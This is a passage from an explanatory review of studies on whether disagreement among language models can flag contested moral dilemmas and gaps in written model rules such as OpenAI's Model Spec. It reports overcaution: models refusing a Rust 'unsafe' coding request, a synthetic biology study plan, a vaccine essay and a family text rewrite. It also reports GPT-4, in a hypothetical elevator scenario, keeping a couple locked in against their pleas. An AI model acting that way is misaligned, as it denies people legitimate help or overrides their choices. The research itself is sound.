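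Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on each person's ten remaining decisions. None of the models had tossed a coin before fine-tuning, but they often did afterwards. The best model predicted 66% of the decisions, up from 45%, while a simple decision tree trained on the same data predicted 64%. In more than 60% of the cases where the models tossed a coin, the person had chosen a patient, and the models failed to predict more than 75% of people's coin tosses.

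Those last two figures may not reflect a failure to recognise hard cases, because the prompts didn't identify whose decision the model was predicting. If 30% of people would toss a coin over every pair, a model that tossed at the same rate would do so in only 30% of the cases where a person did, and 70% of its tosses would fall where a person had chosen. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to hesitate. To find out whether it learns which pairs to hesitate over, researchers would have to compare the share of people who toss a coin over each pair with the model's probability of doing so.

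### Does added noise help?

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tried to make models less confident without retraining them. They gave 32 open models scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. There were 1,000 scenarios for each of nine factors, including the number of lives, the victims' ages and whether the car has to swerve. The researchers calculated the entropy of the probabilities that each model gave to the answers "1" and "2".

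The models' confidence depended more on which model was answering than on which factor was at stake in the dilemma. People strongly prefer to save more lives but have no firm preference between swerving and staying in lane. Most models were about equally confident about both, which is some evidence that they weren't less confident where people are less sure.

Kwon and colleagues split the entropy with the formula used for ensembles, but with scenarios in place of models. Total entropy is the entropy of one model's average answer over all scenarios, and mutual information measures how much its answer depends on the scenario. Here are two imaginary models:

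| Probability of choosing "1" | Total entropy | Average entropy per scenario | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in every scenario | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90% in half the scenarios, 10% in the other half | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The second model has more than twice the total entropy, but it is no less sure of any single answer.

The researchers then applied dropout while the models answered, randomly switching off 5% or 10% of their attention weights. Total entropy and mutual information rose, while average entropy per scenario hardly changed. By these measures, the models' answers came to depend more on the scenario, but the models didn't become more hesitant about individual dilemmas on average.

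With 10% dropout, the answers of 24 of the 32 models also moved closer to people's, while seven moved further away and one stayed the same. Kwon and colleagues measured this by comparing how strongly each factor swayed a model with how strongly it had swayed people in a large survey called the Moral Machine. Models whose mutual information rose more tended to shift more towards people's answers.

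They conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human preferences. But the comparison averages over thousands of scenarios, so it can't show whether a model hesitates over the ones that divide people. For example, a model might always spare the younger group, while people do so 80% of the time in one scenario and 55% in another. Adding noise that lowered the model's rate to 80% in both would bring it closer to people in each, but the model would still be equally sure about a fairly clear case and a contested one.

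In a smaller check, three people judged 100 questions, and dropout reduced one model's mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263. If the two choices are scored as 0 and 1, the improved model still did worse than a program that always answers 50%, whose error could not exceed 0.25.

Dropout might make a better flag if repeated runs disagreed most about contested dilemmas, but Kwon and colleagues didn't measure disagreement between runs. They think models should ideally learn moral uncertainty from their training data instead of having noise added afterwards.

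### Leading models share their reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the verdicts and reasons that three people and several models gave for each of 500 items from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the items. Two people agreed with each other on 88% of items, and two of these models agreed on 91%.

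For some items, respondents also picked the moral principles behind their verdict from a list of ten that included avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. To compare two respondents, the researchers divided the number of principles both had picked by the number at least one had picked.

| Who is compared | Overlap on everyday wrongs | Overlap on duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 |
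| Two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |

A person's reasons and a model's overlapped only a little less than two people's did, so the models' reasons weren't far outside the human range. The larger difference was that the leading models resembled each other much more than people did.

One item asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." The people and the models all rejected the excuse. Most of the people labeled it irrelevant to the toll, but all the models labeled it morally wrong. In items about duties, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, and models cited it much less. A panel of such models might agree too readily that a son may publish the diary his mother made him promise to keep private.

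The raters came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about panels of commercial models, which share errors on factual questions and here also shared moral reasons. If three of them agree about a case and give the same reason, that is much weaker evidence that the case is settled than the same agreement among three people. Asking each model for its reasons may also add less variety than a developer expects.

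Some researchers already use agreement among models to decide which moral questions are clear. To remove ambiguous questions, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) keeps only those on which at least seven of nine models agree. This filter may still keep many questions that divide people.

Models and people can even show opposite patterns of agreement. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), both judged whether passages were moralizing. Models agreed on more of the moralizing passages (43%) than the contrasting ones (24%), while people agreed on fewer (22% and 57%). Recognising moralizing language is a different task from judging an action, but the result shows that researchers need to test whether models disagree where people do before relying on that assumption.

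### Asking the model to abstain

Instead of using an ensemble, a developer could have one model flag unclear cases. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets, including MoralChoice, to test whether models withhold a definite answer when they should. Larger models were hardly better at this, and subjective questions were among those that remained difficult. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but they then gave a definite final answer.

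These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models similarly recognised unsolvable problems internally but still tried to answer them. A model's reasoning or internal numbers may therefore signal an unclear case better than its final answer does.

More recent models also fill in missing information without mentioning it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model on questions that the given preferences don't settle. For example, if someone ranks items A, B, C and D from best to worst, the ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have A and D or B and C. On questions like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the single best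 item, even when that bundle contained nothing else and the other contained 20 items. They seldom said that they were making an assumption.

Every model fills the gap in the same way, like an ensemble whose members all judge the diary by harm, so neither disagreement nor abstention would reveal the gap. On questions about incomplete rankings, however, the models erred in different directions. GPT-5.2 and the open model tended to say too soon that two items couldn't be compared, while the other two tended to give an answer when none followed from the ranking. A panel might then disagree whether or not the ranking settled the question.

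Offering the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. On the incomplete rankings, it made Gemini better at recognising questions with no answer, but Claude also chose that option for questions that had an answer.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, studied models' overuse of abstention with true-or-false logic questions. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When the researchers removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding an option to questions that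 already had four answers had little effect.

Ling and colleagues argue that models partly imitate the surface pattern of abstention. The models abstained too often, but the study's figures suggest that they did so mostly on harder questions. When "Unknown" was available, they were right on about 91% of the questions they answered, compared with about 79% of all questions when they had to answer every one.

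A moral classifier that can answer "wrong", "permissible" or "unclear" makes the same kind of choice that these three-way questions require. Before relying on "unclear" as a flag, a developer should measure how often the model chooses it for cases that nobody finds hard, such as reading a flatmate's diary without permission. If it chooses "unclear" for 30% of those cases and 35% of contested ones, the answer is a very poor guide to which cases people disagree over.

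### The missing experiment

Most of the studies of moral judgments measured how uncertain a single model was. Few compared models with each other, and fewer still had enough human verdicts on each case to show how evenly people were divided.

| Study | Compares models' answers with each other? | Measures one model's uncertainty? | Human verdicts on individual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | yes | yes | three raters for clear scenarios, none for ambiguous ones |
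| Sauter and Schirmer | no | yes | a survey on 20 scenarios |
| *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* | only as a pooled panel | yes, by repeated sampling | about 32 per dilemma |
| Dickerson and colleagues | no | yes, by repeated sampling and coin tosses | many for a few pairs of patients |
| Kwon and colleagues | no, only their confidence | yes | overall preferences for each factor |
| Machidon and colleagues | yes | no | three per item |

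None of these papers reports whether models disagree more with each other about the dilemmas that divide people more. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* comes closest, but it pools the answers from all the models in its panel, so a 60–40 split could mean that the models disagree with each other or that each model's own answers vary.

Researchers could answer the question by giving dilemmas with known human splits to two ensembles, one made of copies of a moral classifier trained with different seeds and the other of models from several companies. For each dilemma, they would record the average entropy, the mutual information between models, how often the models abstain, and how far the case is from the classifier's training data. They could then check whether adding mutual information to the other three measures better predicts the human split. If it doesn't, a developer looking for contested cases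 could use one model's uncertainty instead of running an ensemble.

Much of the human data already exists. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses 56 dilemmas with about 309 written responses each, which researchers could sort into verdicts. For an evenly divided dilemma, 309 responses would estimate the share of people on each side with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for 32 verdicts. But 56 dilemmas are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A measured correlation of 0.4 between model disagreement and human division could reflect a true value from about 0.15 to 0.6. With the 1,618 Reddit dilemmas, the range would be about 0.36 to 0.44, so the larger set is the better place to start.

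## Using disagreement to find gaps in written rules

Developers also train language models on written rules, such as the Model Spec, which OpenAI publishes to describe how its models should behave. If models trained on the same rules disagree about a case, the wording may be at fault. Deciding the diary case settles only that request, but adding a rule about dead people's papers could settle every similar one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one of the company's usual reasons for revising the document is that reasonable readers resolve an ambiguity differently.

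### Twelve models and 300,000 requests

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, they had language models write a user request that made it hard to honour both values. In one request, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson, which sets creativity against moral instruction. They also produced versions in which the user already leans strongly towards one of the values. They analysed about 300,000 distinct requests.

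Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. To compare the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and then matched every answer to a point on the scale. Each answer therefore has two scores, one for each value. Zhang and colleagues took the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger one:

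disagreement = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

If six models score 6 for creativity and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold used for high disagreement. A request can reach this threshold only if at least two models' scores differ by 3 or more points.

The researchers examined the five OpenAI models to find out whether disagreement was related to the rules. They chose OpenAI because its specification was the only detailed one available to the public. Three language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as judges. Each read the whole specification and marked every answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if most judges marked it non-compliant or ambiguous.

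All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests with low disagreement and 9.7% of those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues reason that when five models give very different answers, at least one should satisfy a clear specification. If none does, perhaps no answer could have satisfied it.

One conflict they found is between the Spec's instruction to "assume best intentions" and its safety rules. When a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses, providing it may break the safety rules, and refusing means assuming the worst about the user. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, so a hard safety rule overrides a default. But the ranking helps only if a reader can tell whether the safety rule covers the request, and the Spec's section on restricted content did not mention the risks this request raises.

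Another request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model's answer stressed fairness and another's the market. The judges found that both answers broke the rules about objectivity, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that such questions always have a neutral answer.

### Whether the rules are at fault

A bad rule is only one possible reason for a failure. Zhang and colleagues also compared 1,000 randomly chosen requests with 1,000 on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly:

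| | Random requests | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| No model failed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one model failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five models failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

All five models failed 4.6 times as often on requests where the models disagreed as on randomly sampled requests, and at least one failed 3.4 times as often. Among the requests on which any model failed, all five failed about 6% of the time in the disagreement sample and 5% in the random sample, a difference small enough to be chance. Disagreement therefore mainly predicted that some model would fail, which could be the model's fault. It is weaker evidence that the rules left no acceptable answer.

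The judges are another weak point. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time on whether an answer passed, compared with 52% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge, o3, was also among the five models being tested. The size of the effect also depends on how the votes are counted. If a single judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five models failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7%.

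The judges' disagreements can also point to a gap in the Spec. Zhang and colleagues checked them and concluded that most came from different readings of the Spec, not from judges overlooking something. In one case, a model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis for social media. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the refusal because the Spec lets a model push back when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the Spec lets models transform text that users supply. The Spec's maintainers could say which provision takes priority.

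The models also differ in ability, training and the software around them. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust, some larger models refused, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. Claude 4 Opus refused to help plan a course of study in synthetic biology because of a separate safety filter. A new rule would fix neither problem. OpenAI adds that training can lag behind changes to the Spec, so models released at different times may disagree even if the current text is clear.

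Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to contain conflicts, so their percentages don't show how often rules conflict in ordinary use. Pressing a model to choose can also make it look more committed than it is. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values and allowed the answers "depends" and "equal preference". Every model gave one of those answers at least 48% of the time. The models in the Spec test could hedge because they wrote free replies, but many of the users had demanded one-sided replies.

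Searching for disagreement also misses faults that all the models share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the Spec's commitment to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Models can also disagree when none of them has broken the Spec. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The judges found that all the answers complied. Zhang and colleagues think the Spec should distinguish better answers from worse ones here, which is reasonable, though a specification can also deliberately leave such choices to the model.

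*Beyond Leaderboards*, a 2026 paper on testing models that write software, calls disagreement strong evidence that something deserves a look, but notes that two different outputs may both be valid. In software, a test can often settle which program is wrong. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes such a test for the rules by which computers exchange messages. Language models proposed places where the written rules were incomplete, and researchers then checked whether two independently written programs behaved differently there. They did in 60 cases, and in 32 of those the programs took conflicting actions, such as one accepting what the other rejected.

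This is better evidence of a gap than disagreement alone, because someone had identified the incomplete passage before the programs gave different results. Nobody can run a program to find out whether publishing the diary is wrong, but an editor can likewise revise a rule only after finding the words in it that permit both answers. The pattern of dissent also helps show whether a rule has a gap. When an undecided voter asked which presidential candidate to choose, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 each named a candidate. Zhang and colleagues treat Grok 4's answer as bad behaviour by the model, not as a gap in the rules.

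They tested a version of the Spec from April 2025, and OpenAI may have fixed some of its faults since then. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, partly to help models use judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also updates the account of how to resolve conflicts between instructions. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions and points out that the five values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. If he is right, repeating the test would probably reveal new disagreements.

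### Reasonable people reading one rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) studies the wording of rules more directly. In one example, GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. A couple wants to go to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus. GPT-4 chose to shut them in and kept the doors closed even after 16 imagined hours of shouting and crying. The First Law does not specify whether imprisonment counts as harm, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 obeyed it.

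He and colleagues borrow the idea of a panel of "reasonable interpreters" from law, where courts face the same problem. An interpreter is reasonable if its method relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification, and doesn't contradict itself. Each interpreter decides whether a model's reply obeys the rule, and the entropy of their votes measures how ambiguous the rule is in that case. With five interpreters, a vote of 4 to 1 gives 0.72 bits of entropy and 3 to 2 gives 0.97.

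The panel consisted of five openly available models from three families. It assessed real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, against 56 rules derived from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half of the conversations. The models failed to agree on 94% of conversations for the most disputed rule, which requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

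The models' disagreement on 94% of ordinary conversations is more likely to be about whether the rule applied at all than about difficult questions of equality. For example, a reply about fixing a printer neither recognises nor denies a right to equality. He et al. note that the usual way of training on such principles doesn't check whether a principle is relevant. An editor could remove much of this disagreement by adding "where the conversation concerns people's rights" to the rule, without deciding anything controversial.

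### Fixing the reading or rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to keep the rule and tell every interpreter to read it the same way. They adapted 12 methods from legal practice, such as reading the words narrowly or reading them in light of their purpose, and tried each on the five most disputed rules with 5,000 conversations. No method worked best for every rule. Reading for purpose reduced average entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 bits for a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For a rule about preferring human control, treating anything the rule doesn't mention as deliberately left out reduced entropy from 0.64 to 0.43 bits, but refusing to extend the rule to situations it doesn't address raised it slightly, to 0.67.

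Agreement among interpreters does not show that they are using the right method. If all of them had to read "harm" as physical injury, they would quickly agree that publishing a diary harms nobody, even if it humiliated the author's sister.

The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. Here a single judge model read each rule in all 12 ways, which gave 12 verdicts per conversation. A second model proposed new wordings. In the more successful version, the researchers trained it with a reward for wordings on which the 12 readings agreed and a smaller reward for staying close to the original text. They then tested the new wordings on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting. One rule changed like this:

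| | A response... | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment | 0.265 |
| After | must not "promote or condone" any of these | 0.027 |

The other four rules improved by similar amounts, from between 0.32 and 0.41 bits to less than 0.1.

The new wording is clearly better for a conversation about soup. Under the old wording, a literal reader could fail a recipe because it didn't oppose torture, while both literal and generous readers should pass it under the new one. But the new wording also changes the rule from requiring a model to oppose torture to requiring it not to support torture. If a user writes an essay praising the torture of prisoners and asks a model to correct the spelling, a reply that only corrects the spelling arguably breaks the old rule and obeys the new one. People might reasonably disagree about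 which rule a model should follow.

He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can change a rule's meaning. They asked seven people to compare the old and new texts, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the selected revisions. But the seven compared wordings, not verdicts on particular conversations, and a change like the one about spelling is easy to miss until the rule is applied to a case it affects.

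A simpler method prompted a model for new wordings and kept whichever produced the least disagreement on a set of difficult conversations. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every response include a "song or rhyme" promoting safety. This wording scored well because readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme. He et al. conclude that a person needs to review revised rules, and accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its makers intended.

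It is also unclear how much the rewritten rules would help separate models agree. He and colleagues tested them on one model reading in 12 ways, and disagreement among one model's readings can differ greatly from disagreement among models. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other, yet it was among the most stable across the single model's 12 readings, with an entropy of at most 0.03 bits. The torture rule was among the most ambiguous for the single model, but the five models were unanimous about it in 76% of conversations. An editor should therefore test a new wording on the models that originally disagreed.

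### When a definition settles a moral question

Removing disagreement is an improvement when people already agree about the cases and the rule expressed their view badly, as with the soup recipe. It is less clearly an improvement when the rule was unclear because people are divided.

Suppose a company's rule forbids its models from helping to publish private information without the consent of the person concerned. The models disagree about the diary because some take "person" to include the dead. An editor adds a definition: "A person means a living individual." Every model now approves the request, and entropy falls to zero. The editor has decided that the dead have no claim to privacy, the question that had divided people, though the new text looks like a technical clarification. Defining "person" to include the dead would have produced just as much agreement.

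The company may still be entitled to decide this, since somebody has to, and a published definition at least gives critics something to object to. But it would be wrong to adopt the definition because it lowers a disagreement score, without noticing that it takes a side.

An editor can check for this by looking at the verdicts that change. Suppose the models split on 100 requests under the old wording, but approve 90 and refuse 10 under the new one. The editor asks people who haven't seen either wording to judge all 100. If nearly everyone agrees with the new verdicts, the revision has made the rule clearer. If people divide 60 to 40 on most of them, the definition involves a moral choice, and the people with authority over the rules should make it openly and record the objections. The editor should also recheck requests that the models agreed about before, since a definition written for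 diaries may change the verdict on medical records of the dead.

This check matters more for rules than for single decisions. A reviewer who wrongly approves one diary affects one family, but a wrong definition affects every later request. None of those requests will be flagged, because the models now agree.

### Precise rules and open standards

OpenAI argues that precise, public rules let people tell whether surprising behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and argue for a change. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would in effect decide what that means, and nobody outside could debate where the limits should be. The company also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve this problem, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide people's behaviour or to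 prevent arbitrary enforcement, and a rule that different models interpret differently has a similar defect.

One argument for open standards is that nobody can foresee every case. A precise ban on vehicles in the park also keeps out ambulances, and using a definition to narrow Hart's penumbra of unclear cases can make such mistakes more likely. Legislators, He and colleagues add, sometimes leave a law vague on purpose, so that it can adapt to new circumstances or be passed by people who disagree about the details. If a company's staff agree that models should respect the dead, but not on what respect requires, the company might do better with that standard than with a definition that half of them reject. OpenAI also acknowledges that explicit rules can't capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

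Which side is right depends largely on who applies the rule. An open standard works tolerably well in law because judges publish their reasons, higher courts correct them, and earlier rulings limit later ones. He and colleagues argue that ambiguity is riskier for AI because model training has no comparable safeguards. Without them, how a model applies an open standard depends mostly on what it happened to learn.

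Sending cases to a person can help fill gaps in a written rule if reviewers record their reasons and later reviewers can consult them. After 20 decisions about diaries, an editor could base a definition on those reasons, which would be a better guide than a disagreement score. Until then, the rule can specify who decides without settling whether the dead have a right to privacy: "Send requests to publish a dead person's private papers to a reviewer." Models could apply that sentence consistently.
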